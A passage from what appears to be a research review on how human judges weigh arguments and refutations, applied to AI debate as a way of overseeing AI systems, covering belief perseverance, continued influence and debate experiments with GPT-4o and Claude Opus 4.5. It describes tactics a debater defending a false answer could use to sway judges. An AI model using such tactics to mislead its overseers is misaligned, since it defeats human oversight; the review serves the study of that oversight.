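Dung's labels cannot show that an argument makes a claim somewhat more likely. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford (2007) proposed measuring an argument's strength by how much it should change a person's belief. They used Bayes' rule, which can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

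Suppose a judge thinks a shop was equally likely to have been open or closed last Sunday, so the odds are 1 to 1. A debater arguing that it was open points out that the lights were on. If the lights are on 80% of the time when the shop is open and 20% of the time when it is closed, the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds become 4 to 1, and the judge should be 80% confident that the shop was open.

The opponent now says that a cleaner turns on the lights on Sundays when the shop is closed. If the judge believes this and thinks the lights are on 80% of the time whether the shop is open or closed, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the judge's confidence returns to 50%. The first debater replies that the cleaner was away. If the judge is 75% sure of this, the probability of lights in a closed shop is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.80/0.35, or about 2.3, and the judge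 should be about 70% confident that the shop is open.

The judge's confidence went from 80% to 50% to 70%, much like the ratings in Dubai, although the judge reasoned correctly from the stated probabilities. Confidence would have recovered fully if the judge had been certain that the cleaner was away. If the judge had already allowed for a cleaner in the original estimate, the reply could have raised confidence above 80%. Partial recovery can therefore be reasonable, depending on how good the reply is.

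Oaksford and Hahn (2004) tested this approach on arguments from ignorance, which textbooks often treat as fallacies. One such argument is that a drug is safe because tests have found no side effects. People rated these arguments as stronger when they rested on more tests, as Bayes' rule predicts. But an argument can be strong in this sense and still support a false conclusion, especially if the judge has the probabilities wrong.

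Debaters also choose which evidence to present. A debater assigned a false answer will search for anything that seems to support it, and a capable debater will often find something. If debaters can produce equally convincing arguments for true and false answers, judges should not change their minds just because one debater has a convincing argument.

### Rebuttal in front of an audience

The experiments above mostly used a few short sentences. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019) studied a more realistic exchange, in which an advocate for science answered someone who denied a scientific finding. They ran six online experiments with 1,773 people, five about vaccination and one about climate change. Participants heard or read the denier's statements, then got one of two kinds of reply, both kinds, or no reply.

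In one discussion, the denier argued that nobody should expect people to accept a vaccine that was not 100% safe. A topic rebuttal gave facts about the vaccine's safety. A technique rebuttal pointed out that the denier was demanding the impossible, since no medical product is 100% safe. The technique rebuttal is close to undercutting, because it shows that being less than 100% safe is a poor reason to refuse a vaccine.

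The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. Topic rebuttals reduced the damage to people's attitudes by 0.21 and to their intentions by 0.33 (these figures can be read like *d*). Technique rebuttals reduced the damage to both by 0.31. Schmid and Betsch found no clear benefit from combining the two types, so a debater with limited space may do about as well with only one.

Schmid and Betsch also found no evidence that replying backfired, even among people who were more suspicious of vaccines. But they describe public debate as only one part of the effort against misinformation, and Jesse Singal, writing for the British Psychological Society, warns against expecting too much from this kind of debunking.

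In these experiments the advocate was always right and always spoke last, so they show that a correct rebuttal can persuade people, but not that people would reject a false one. A dishonest debater could just as easily accuse an honest opponent of demanding the impossible, and the judge would have to know enough about the subject to see that the accusation was unfair.

Teachers and science writers use a similar method in refutation texts, which state a common misconception, say that it is wrong and explain the correct view. A text might say that many people think summer comes when the Earth is closer to the Sun, that this is wrong, and that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. In *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) combined 294 effect sizes from 71 articles and found that refutation texts reduced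 misconceptions more than other texts did. None of the 26 factors they examined clearly changed the size of the benefit.

These results are better evidence of movement toward the truth than most persuasion studies provide, because the researchers measured whether people gave up false beliefs. But the people who wrote the texts faced no opponent and knew the right answer. The results support stating an opponent's error explicitly before correcting it, though the meta-analysis *Debunking* found that corrected claims can keep some of their influence.

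### Judging other people's arguments

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and evaluate others' arguments. They predict that people will be biased and careless when they produce arguments, but more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. If so, people are better suited to judging a debate than to reasoning alone.

Mercier and Sperber argue that people can recognise a good argument that they failed to find themselves. Part of their evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. In an experiment by Moshman and Geil (1998), 9% of people working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups.

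Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested the prediction more directly. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later they evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who did not recognize their own argument rejected it. They were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong, so they were not simply being harsher on other people's arguments.

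However, the researchers had also misled participants about their original answers, so the disguised argument contradicted what participants thought was their own view. Some of the extra scrutiny may have come from this disagreement rather than from the belief that someone else had written the argument. A judge who already agrees with a debater may therefore examine that debater's arguments less carefully.

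Other experiments show that people can be poor at evaluating arguments they did not write. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked participants whether conclusions followed from short passages. Participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. People who evaluate others' arguments better than their own may also still evaluate them poorly if their own reasoning is careless.

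The selection task has another advantage over many debates, because most people can check the correct solution once someone explains it. In a debate, a judge who has not read the source material or lacks the expertise may be unable to check the decisive step. In some debates, even the honest debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw, which leaves the judge with no clear rebuttal to evaluate.

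## Beliefs that persist after refutation

Confidence partly recovered in the Dubai experiment, which may have been reasonable because the replies were only partly convincing. A stricter test needs a refutation that completely discredits the original evidence. Psychologists began running such tests in the 1970s and found that beliefs often survived the refutation, an effect they called belief perseverance.

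### When the evidence turns out to be invented

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The basic procedure had three steps:

1. A participant tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity, and the experimenter told her that she had done well or badly.
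2. The experimenter then explained that this result was random and had nothing to do with her answers.
3. The participant rated her ability and predicted how well she would do in future.

Participants understood and accepted the explanation, but those first told they had done well still rated themselves higher than those told they had done badly. In the second experiment, other students watched the session and overheard the explanation. Ross and colleagues report that these observers also kept their first impression of the participant's ability, so wounded or flattered pride cannot fully account for the effect. When the experimenters also described how first impressions can persist after they are refuted, participants' false beliefs about their own ability generally disappeared.

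*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) tested a belief about the world, which is closer to what most debates are about. Stanford undergraduates read about two firefighters, one successful and one a failure, and saw each man's answers to a test of willingness to take risks. The successful firefighter was the one who took more risks for half of the students, and the more cautious one for the other half. The students had to work out how risk-taking was related to success.

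Some students then wrote an explanation of the relationship. Either version is easy to explain, since a good firefighter may need the courage to take necessary risks or the sense to avoid needless ones. The experimenters then told two-thirds of the students that the case studies were fictitious, that other students had received the opposite evidence, and that nobody on the research team knew the true relationship. All the students then reported their own beliefs anonymously.

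In the first experiment, everyone who saw the case studies wrote an explanation, and withdrawing the evidence weakened their beliefs only slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance. The second experiment, with usable results from 60 students, compared students who had written an explanation with students who had not. Each number below is the difference in average belief between students whose cases favoured risk-taking and students whose cases favoured caution. A difference of zero would mean that the evidence had no lasting effect.

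| Measure | Evidence not withdrawn, no explanation | Evidence withdrawn, no explanation | Evidence withdrawn after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated difference in risky choices between successful and failed firefighters (percentage points) | 111.4 | 53.5 | 74.3 |
| The same difference on new test questions (percentage points) | 80.6 | 36.0 | 67.6 |
| Predictions for four new trainees (largest possible gap: 8) | 5.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

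Anderson and colleagues also combined the three measures into one score. Their test statistics imply that about 39% of the gap on this score survived among students who had not written an explanation, and about 74% among those who had. These percentages are rough because each group had only ten students for each version of the evidence, but the difference between them was unlikely to be due to chance.

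An explanation can outlast the evidence because it does not depend on that evidence. A student who has reasoned that firefighters need courage still has that reason after learning that neither firefighter existed. In Pollock's terms, the experimenters undercut the evidence but said nothing against the explanation. The first experiment gives this account some further support, since beliefs survived better among students who wrote a general causal explanation than among those who only restated what the two cases showed. In the second experiment, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

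Anderson and colleagues accept that keeping some of the belief may be reasonable, because the cases might have drawn a student's attention to a real cause or to genuine evidence the student already had. But they assigned the two versions at random and produced opposite beliefs with equal ease, and those beliefs cannot both be correct. One student who had seen the positive version warned them that nobody would believe the negative one.

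A debater could take advantage of this by getting the judge to think about why a false answer would make sense before the opponent discredits the evidence for it. The opponent would then also have to answer the judge's own explanation, which may never come up in the debate.

### The warehouse fire

People can also remember a correction and still use the information it corrected, which psychologists call continued influence. The standard task for studying it comes from Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988). Johnson and Seifert (1993) adapted that task for two experiments in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*.

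In the first, 61 students read thirteen short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. The fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet, and the fifth message says the closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Later messages describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. The eleventh says the closet was in fact empty. After reading, the students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on another task, and answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

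Of the students who read the correction, 80% recalled it. Yet the group averaged 3.40 answers that relied on the paint and gas, only slightly fewer than the 3.88 among students who read no correction. A third group read from the start that the closet was empty, but also that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. They averaged only 1.13 such answers, although 80% remembered what the shop sold. Information therefore seems to keep its influence because it explains something in the story, not merely because it is easy to remember.

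When Johnson and Seifert asked students directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% named the paint and gas, and this figure includes those who had no reason to doubt that the closet was full. The refuted claim mostly influenced answers about details such as the smoke and the explosions. A debate verdict is more like an answer to the direct question, so these experiments may exaggerate how much a refuted claim affects a verdict. The details could still matter if the judge uses them to decide which answer fits the facts better.

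In the second experiment, with 81 students, some read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums, which suggested arson as a possible replacement for the discredited cause.

| What the students read | Answers relying on paint and gas | Answers relying on arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
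| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Empty closet throughout, signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The correction alone made almost no difference. A correction combined with signs of arson closed about three-quarters of the gap between students who still had reason to believe the paint and gas were there and students who had never heard of them. Students in the third row still mentioned the materials almost as often as students who had read no correction.

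Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, also varied when the correction arrived. Students who read the correction immediately after the false message relied on the false information as much as students who read it later. A debater may therefore gain little by answering a false claim immediately rather than later.

### Why an alternative cause helps

Johnson and Seifert attribute this persistence to the gap that a bare denial leaves in the causal story. If the closet was empty, readers no longer know why there were explosions and oily smoke. The discredited cause is the only one available, so they keep using it. Arson can replace it because arson also explains how the fire became so severe.

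Another explanation is that a claim stays in memory alongside its correction. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) reviews theories of this kind. In one, the correction attaches a "false" label to the claim, but people can recall the claim without the label. A question about explosions quickly brings gas cylinders to mind, while remembering that the closet was empty takes more effort. This fits evidence that continued influence grows when people have heard the claim repeatedly, are older or wait longer before answering.

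Another possible explanation is that people never properly connect the correction with the claim when they first hear it. Helping people notice the conflict between the two does make corrections work better. Researchers have also reported that people with less working memory are more likely to keep believing refuted claims, but a later study did not reproduce this.

These explanations are compatible, and all of them predict that an alternative cause will help. It fills the gap in the story and gives people something else to remember when asked about the event. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) recommends an alternative that explains as much as the original claim and is about as complex.

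In an AI debate, the opponent of a false claim usually defends an alternative answer, but that answer may not explain the details that made the false claim convincing. Suppose the debate is about a murder, and one debater accuses an innocent gardener whom a neighbour saw running from the house. The opponent could show that the gardener never touched the weapon, but the judge would still wonder why he ran. The opponent would do better to add that he had just found the body and was running for help.

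An alternative explanation does not have to be true to replace a belief. Johnson and Seifert supplied one by adding signs of arson to their story, and a debater defending the wrong answer can similarly give the judge a neat but false alternative to a true explanation.

### How much influence remains

Researchers who combine the results of these experiments measure a correction effect and a persistence effect. The correction effect is the difference in belief between people who heard only a false claim and people who also heard its correction. The persistence effect is the difference between people who heard both and people who heard neither. Suppose average belief in a claim is 20 on a 100-point scale among people who never heard it, 80 among people who heard only the claim, and 40 among people who also heard a correction. The correction effect is 40 points (80 minus 40), and the persistence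 effect is 20 points (40 minus 20).

*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues, covered 52 effects and 6,878 people. The initial false information had very large effects (*d* = 2.41 to 3.08), and corrections had large ones (1.14 to 1.33). After correction, the false information still had a substantial effect (0.75 to 1.06), which by a rough comparison is about a third of the original.

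False beliefs persisted more when people had generated reasons to support them, as the firefighter experiments would predict. They also seem to persist less when people work out for themselves why the correction is right, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*.

More detailed corrections were associated with larger correction effects but also, to the researchers' surprise, with more persistence of the false beliefs. These are correlations across experiments, so the detail may not have caused either result. For example, experimenters may have written more detailed corrections for claims that were harder to dislodge.

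Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found much less persistence, with an average *r* of −0.05. The negative sign means that the corrections did not remove the whole effect. This is a *d* of only about 0.1, compared with at least 0.75 in the earlier meta-analysis. Both found that some influence remains, but their estimates of its size differ too much for either average to be a safe forecast for AI debates.

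Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when people had heard the false claim several times, when it came from a credible source, or when the correction was delayed. A debater can repeat a claim in every round, but the opponent can usually answer it within minutes. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim. A debater is unlikely to correct its own claim in a zero-sum debate, where admitting an error helps the other side.

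A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Dolores Albarracín seemed to show that corrections did not work for scientific claims. After the researchers fixed some coding errors, the average effect was a *d* of 0.11, which was not distinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, pointed out that this average combined the effect of corrections with the persistence of the false belief, which counted as negative. In the 100-point example, that would mean averaging the 40 points removed with minus 20 for the points that remained. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds, loses five, averages the success with the failure, and concludes that the diet did nothing.

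*Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2025) defends the combined number as a measure of whether corrections win out over false claims. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, and the two sets of results seemed to have opposite publication biases, which combining them helped to balance. The reply puts the correction effect alone at 0.39. This number is more useful for predicting whether a rebuttal will shift a judge's belief, and it means corrections of scientific claims do work, though modestly.

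The wording and layout of a correction may matter less than its content. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, cites evidence that corrections worked equally well whether their tone was rude or neutral, and whether they seemed to come from an algorithm or another user. Some communicators recommend a "truth sandwich", which gives the fact, then the false claim, then the fact again. In two experiments with 1,046 people, *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* found that a correction in this format was highly effective, but no more so than one that began with the false claim.

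### The backfire effect

If corrections could strengthen false beliefs, an honest debater might do better to leave some claims unanswered. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. They called this the backfire effect.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. Their early results, described by the journalism institute Poynter (2016), covered 8,100 people and 36 political topics and showed backfire on only one topic, the same claim about Iraq. The full study, published in 2019, had more than 10,000 participants and 52 topics. On average, corrections moved people away from the false claims, and Wood and Porter concluded that none of the corrections had backfired. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect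 is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections clearly improved beliefs on 85% of topics among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

The original result may have been real for that claim, wording and audience, but it is a poor guide to corrections in general. Schmid and Betsch's experiments on science denial, described in the previous section, found no backfire either. Ecker and colleagues say that researchers still dispute how people's values affect corrections, but increasingly agree that even unwelcome corrections usually help somewhat.

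Corrections may still help less when they contradict what people already believe. The meta-analysis *Fact-Checking* (2020) found an average effect of *d* = 0.29 on political beliefs, but a considerably smaller effect for corrections of this kind. Judges in AI debates who already hold a view may respond the same way, and a later section examines experiments with such judges. For other judges, there is little reason to think that answering a false claim will make it more convincing.

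### Evidence that jurors must ignore

Courts face this problem when a witness mentions inadmissible evidence, which the judge usually tells the jury to disregard. In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. They found that inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and that the instruction to disregard it did not fully remove the effect.

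These studies measured verdicts, so they match debate more closely than questions about the cause of an explosion do. But courts often exclude believable evidence, such as a genuine confession that the police recorded illegally, and a juror who wants to reach the right answer has a reason to use it anyway. In an experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers (1997), mock jurors disregarded evidence when the judge excluded it as unreliable, but not when the judge excluded it on a legal technicality. A successful rebuttal in a debate gives the judge reason to think a claim is unreliable, so Steblay and colleagues' average probably overstates how much a refuted claim would affect the verdict.

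Studies of discredited witnesses avoid this difficulty, because the defence attacks the truth of the testimony. Elizabeth Loftus (1974) gave people a summary of a robbery case. 18% voted to convict when there was no eyewitness, and 72% did when there was one. When the defence showed that the eyewitness had very poor sight and had not been wearing glasses, 68% still voted to convict. Later researchers had trouble reproducing this result. Weinberg and Baron (1982), for example, found that mock jurors discounted a discredited eyewitness. People therefore seem able to set aside testimony when they see why it is unreliable, though perhaps not always completely.

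### When the rebuttal fades first

A claim that people reject today may persuade them later. In the 1940s, Hovland and colleagues found that an Army film had changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They called this delayed increase a sleeper effect. Researchers now usually study it by pairing a persuasive message with a discounting cue, which is a reason to distrust the message, such as a warning that its source is unreliable.

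Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, describe three explanations for why a message can become more persuasive over time despite a cue that discredits it, such as an unreliable source. People may forget the cue, they may remember it but stop connecting it with the message, or the cue's effect may fade faster than the message's. Hovland and colleagues gave up the first explanation after finding that people could still name the unreliable source when their opinions had shifted. Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues proposed the third after 17 experiments, in which the sleeper effect appeared mostly when the cue came after the message.

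Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis also found a larger delayed increase in persuasion when the cue came after the message. The increase was larger, too, when the message and the cue both had a strong initial effect, and when people were able and motivated to think about the message. These conditions are all common in debates, where a rebuttal follows the claim it attacks, both may be strong, and the judge is paying attention. But most judges give their verdicts as soon as the debate ends, before a delayed increase could occur.

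### Refuted claims and immediate verdicts

Together, these experiments suggest that a false claim will still have some influence on the judge after the opponent has refuted it, and that it will have less if the rebuttal also explains what really happened. The direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

To illustrate how this could affect accuracy, suppose, as before, that a judge's log-odds of choosing the true side are 0.4, and that one false claim lowers them by 1.2 (both numbers are invented).

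| Response to the false claim | Share of the claim's effect that remains | Log-odds of choosing the true side | Judges who choose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is never made | None | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| No rebuttal | All | −0.8 | 31.0% |
| Rebuttal that only denies the claim | One-third | 0.0 | 50.0% |
| Rebuttal that also gives the real explanation | One-sixth | 0.2 | 55.0% |

Either rebuttal is far better than none, but even the better one leaves the true side with less support than it had at the start. The lingering effect of refuted claims favours the false side if, as seems likely, more of its claims are refuted.

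Giving a verdict immediately protects judges against some of these effects, because they have little time to forget the rebuttal and can reread it if they have a written transcript. This should largely prevent the sleeper effect and reduce failures of memory. Ecker and colleagues report that the benefits of a correction can last for several weeks but sometimes fade sooner. Delay could become a problem if a debate ran over several days, or if judges relied on a refuted claim from one debate when they judged another.

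A quick decision does less to prevent belief perseverance. Anderson and colleagues measured students' beliefs in the same session in which they withdrew the evidence, and Johnson and Seifert waited only about ten minutes after their first memory test. A judge who has already thought of a reason for the false answer, or who has no other explanation for the facts, could still rely on a refuted claim even while remembering the rebuttal.

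Judges in AI debates have one advantage over the people in most of these experiments, who had no reason to doubt what they first read. A judge usually knows from the start that one debater is defending a false answer, and may wait to hear both before forming an explanation. This may not be enough, since Ecker and colleagues report that warnings do not reliably remove the influence of false information, even when people understand the warnings.

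## AI debates before judges who already hold a view

Many judges will have opinions about the question before a debate begins, especially on controversial subjects. The best-known research on how people read conflicting evidence suggests that a debate will do little to change their opinions.

### Mixed evidence and fixed opinions

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deterred murder and the other suggesting that it did not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the penalty, while the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method produced which result, so a preference for one method could not explain the students' reactions.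 The students also read criticisms of each study and its authors' replies, which makes the material quite similar to a debate.

Supporters and opponents each found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, which psychologists call biased assimilation. After reading both studies, the students also reported that their views had become more extreme, which is called attitude polarisation. If debate judges behave the same way, hearing both sides will leave their views unchanged or push them further apart.

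Later research supports Lord and colleagues' finding of biased evidence ratings better than their finding of polarisation. They had asked students how much their attitudes had changed, which people may not know. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) also found biased ratings of the evidence, but little polarisation when they compared attitudes measured before and after reading. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, including one on capital punishment, and found no evidence that unwelcome information strengthened people's existing views.

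A judge can also keep the same verdict without reading the evidence unfairly. Suppose a debate is between answers A and B, A is correct, and the debate contains evidence that is three times as likely if A is correct as if B is. A judge who was 60% confident in B should now be about 67% confident in A, and will change sides. A judge who was 80% confident in B should still be about 57% confident in B, and will keep the same verdict despite giving the evidence its full weight. An unchanged verdict therefore doesn't show whether a judge gave the evidence less weight because it was unwelcome, which is biased assimilation.

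Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann (2026) found that people's prior beliefs affected their ratings of everyday arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. A debate judge may therefore prefer a poor argument for a familiar view to a good argument against it. But the size of this difference depends partly on how much the arguments vary in quality. Rating a single argument also differs from choosing between two answers, because a judge may dislike an argument and still see that the other debater has no reply.

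### Contested claims about COVID-19 and the climate

Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on subjects people have strong opinions about. They recruited judges in the United States with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs, for example about the origin of COVID-19 and whether vaccines and masks work. Each judge evaluated several factual claims after debates or consultancies with GPT-4o. The AI advisers did not know what the judges believed.

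After a debate, the judges were right about roughly 70% of the COVID-19 claims, about ten percentage points more than after consultancy. On climate claims, debate's advantage was about four points. Debate also improved calibration, the match between the judges' confidence and their accuracy.

Rahman and colleagues report that debate made judges less likely to give up a correct answer for a false one. It also helped some sceptical judges who had misjudged a claim move toward the correct answer.

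On the COVID-19 claims, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges but only 4.7 points among sceptical ones. Most of this difference seems to arise because mainstream judges did worse than sceptical ones when they heard from a single adviser (consultancy), rather than because sceptics resisted the debates. Under consultancy, mainstream judges' odds of a correct verdict were about 30% lower, but after debates the two groups were about equally accurate. However, the change in the gap between the groups could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

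Equal accuracy does not prove that the judges' beliefs had no influence. Someone who doubts that masks work may still be right about many other claims, and the debates may have affected the two groups in different ways that cancelled out.

Rahman and colleagues also had two AI models classify the advisers' tactics. Both models detected conflicting evidence in about 67% of debates, compared with 43% to 56% of consultancies. They detected alternative explanations in only 23% to 27% of debates, no more often than in consultancies. Since people give up a false belief more readily when they have another explanation for the facts, the debaters may have underused one of their best tactics.

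### Ten unfamiliar technical topics

Carro and colleagues deliberately chose ten topics on which people were unlikely to have strong opinions, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in living things). Each participant saw only one debate or consultancy session, so an earlier session could not influence a later verdict.

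Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have developed reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. The researchers call people who chose the true statement grounded judges and the others erroneous judges. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

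The participants then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy in a consultancy session, and answered the specific question again. The debaters did not know what the participants believed.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group, an increase that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.028). In the consultancy group, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%. The table gives these results as numbers of people, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

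| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 38 of 92 (41%) | 41 of 80 (51%) |
| Started correct, switched to the false answer | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Started wrong, switched to the true answer | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Correct after | 53 of 92 (58%) | 39 of 80 (49%) |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was that judges who started with the correct answer usually kept it. It did not correct wrong answers more often. A lone consultant seems to have been about equally persuasive whether it defended the truth or a falsehood, while in a debate the honest side could stop a false argument from winning over judges who were already right. This agrees with the reduction in harmful reversals that Rahman and colleagues found.

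### The low starting point

Before the debate, the debate group scored below the 50% expected from guessing and ten points below the consultancy group. A group that starts low by bad luck will tend to improve on a second attempt even if it learns nothing from the debate. The 16-point gain may therefore overstate the effect of debate.

A quarter of the debate group changed their answers, which gives a rough idea of how much the low initial accuracy mattered. If people had been equally likely to switch whether they started right or wrong, about 13 or 14 of the 54 who started wrong would have switched, along with 9 or 10 of the 38 who started right, and accuracy would have risen by about four percentage points.

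If the debate group had started at 51.25%, like the consultancy group, and switched answers at the rates in the table, it would have finished at about 63%, a gain of 12 points. By this estimate, the low start probably accounts for about a quarter of the observed gain. This assumes that the extra wrong answers in the debate group were no easier to correct than the others. If many of them were unlucky guesses that people readily gave up, the low start could account for more.

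The difference between the groups came almost entirely from the erroneous judges. Only 20% of the erroneous judges in the debate group initially gave the correct specific answer, compared with 37.5% in the consultancy group. Grounded judges started at about 60% in both groups.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is less conclusive than the change within the debate group. Final accuracy was about nine points higher with debate, but by a rough calculation the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. The changes in accuracy differ by 19 points in favour of debate, with an interval from about 2 to 36. The debate group started out less accurate, which the comparison of final accuracy doesn't take into account. But if that low start was partly chance, some improvement would be expected anyway, and the difference in changes would overstate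 debate's effect. The results favour debate, but measuring by how much would take an experiment with several hundred judges.

Some of the answers counted as correct may also be wrong. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having experts in the relevant fields check them. One general statement they count as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. A well-informed judge might reasonably reject this, because researchers have printed tissues and simple structures but not a working human heart or kidney.

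### Initial beliefs and confidence

Erroneous judges improved more after debate than grounded judges did, with accuracy rising from 20% to 44% compared with 62% to 70%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own after correction, and the erroneous judges still did worse than random guessing.

The erroneous judges may have improved more just because more of them started out wrong. Among judges who started with the wrong specific answer, 13 of 36 erroneous judges (36%) and 6 of 18 grounded judges (33%) corrected it. Biased assimilation predicts that a wrong answer will be harder to correct when it fits the judge's general belief. These rates show no sign of that effect, but the groups are too small to rule it out.

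Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of a debate carried over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the American ban on supersonic flights might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. If the debate had changed their general belief about supersonic aircraft, they should have done better on the new question too.

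Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the new one. Some of this improvement could reflect an easier second question, and the final accuracy was not reliably above chance (95% interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues interpret the similar final accuracy in their two debate experiments as a sign that the benefit transferred. But the true difference between the experiments could plausibly have been as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the similarity is weak evidence of transfer.

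Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 but did not improve accuracy. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68. Hearing only one adviser seems to have made people surer but no more accurate, which would be dangerous if developers treated confident verdicts as reliable.

After a debate, judges' confidence was a better indicator of whether their verdicts were correct. For this analysis, Carro and colleagues combined the debate group with people who read a debate before joining a panel of judges. Overall, 61% of their verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. Developers could train AI systems on the confident verdicts alone, but at that threshold they would lose almost three-quarters of the data.

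People who were less confident before the debate improved by about four points more than confident people, though this difference could be due to chance. People with weaker opinions may need less evidence to change them.

AI judges with assigned beliefs sometimes behaved more like the students in the capital punishment study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 86% to 99% when Carro and colleagues instructed it to hold a true general belief, but lowered it from 17% to 6% when they instructed it to hold a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved under both instructions. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it for strong reasons, so GPT-5.2 may have been following instructions rather than resisting evidence. Even if it was resisting evidence, a model told to hold a belief is a poor substitute for a person who holds it.

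### Believing that the AI is usually right

A judge with no opinion about the question may still have a strong opinion about the AI. In most consultancy experiments, the adviser is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it will do no better than chance. In ordinary use, people know that a good model is usually right, so they may start out believing its answer and look for reasons to keep believing it.

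*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in two experiments on simple methods of AI-assisted oversight. The version published in 2026 describes a preliminary experiment in which 192 people answered difficult questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could talk to an AI model, and half also saw short arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could only talk to it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw the paired arguments were right 73% of the time, so neither group did better than the model they were supposed to be checking.

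In the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants read an answer from GPT-4 and could research it online. Half also received research questions from the same model, meant to help them check its claims. This help gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

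Neither experiment tested a debate with several rounds, so the debaters could not attack each other's replies. Recchia and colleagues also caution that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods of oversight, but they suggest that people who see the AI's preferred answer first may use the rest of the evidence to confirm it. A debate would reduce this danger by hiding which answer the model favours, although a judge might still guess it from the quality of the arguments.

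People working with AI can also get good results by simply deferring to it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment on factual questions and found that participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. Either way, higher accuracy did not necessarily mean that people had learned to spot the model's mistakes.

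### Do these results contradict belief perseverance?

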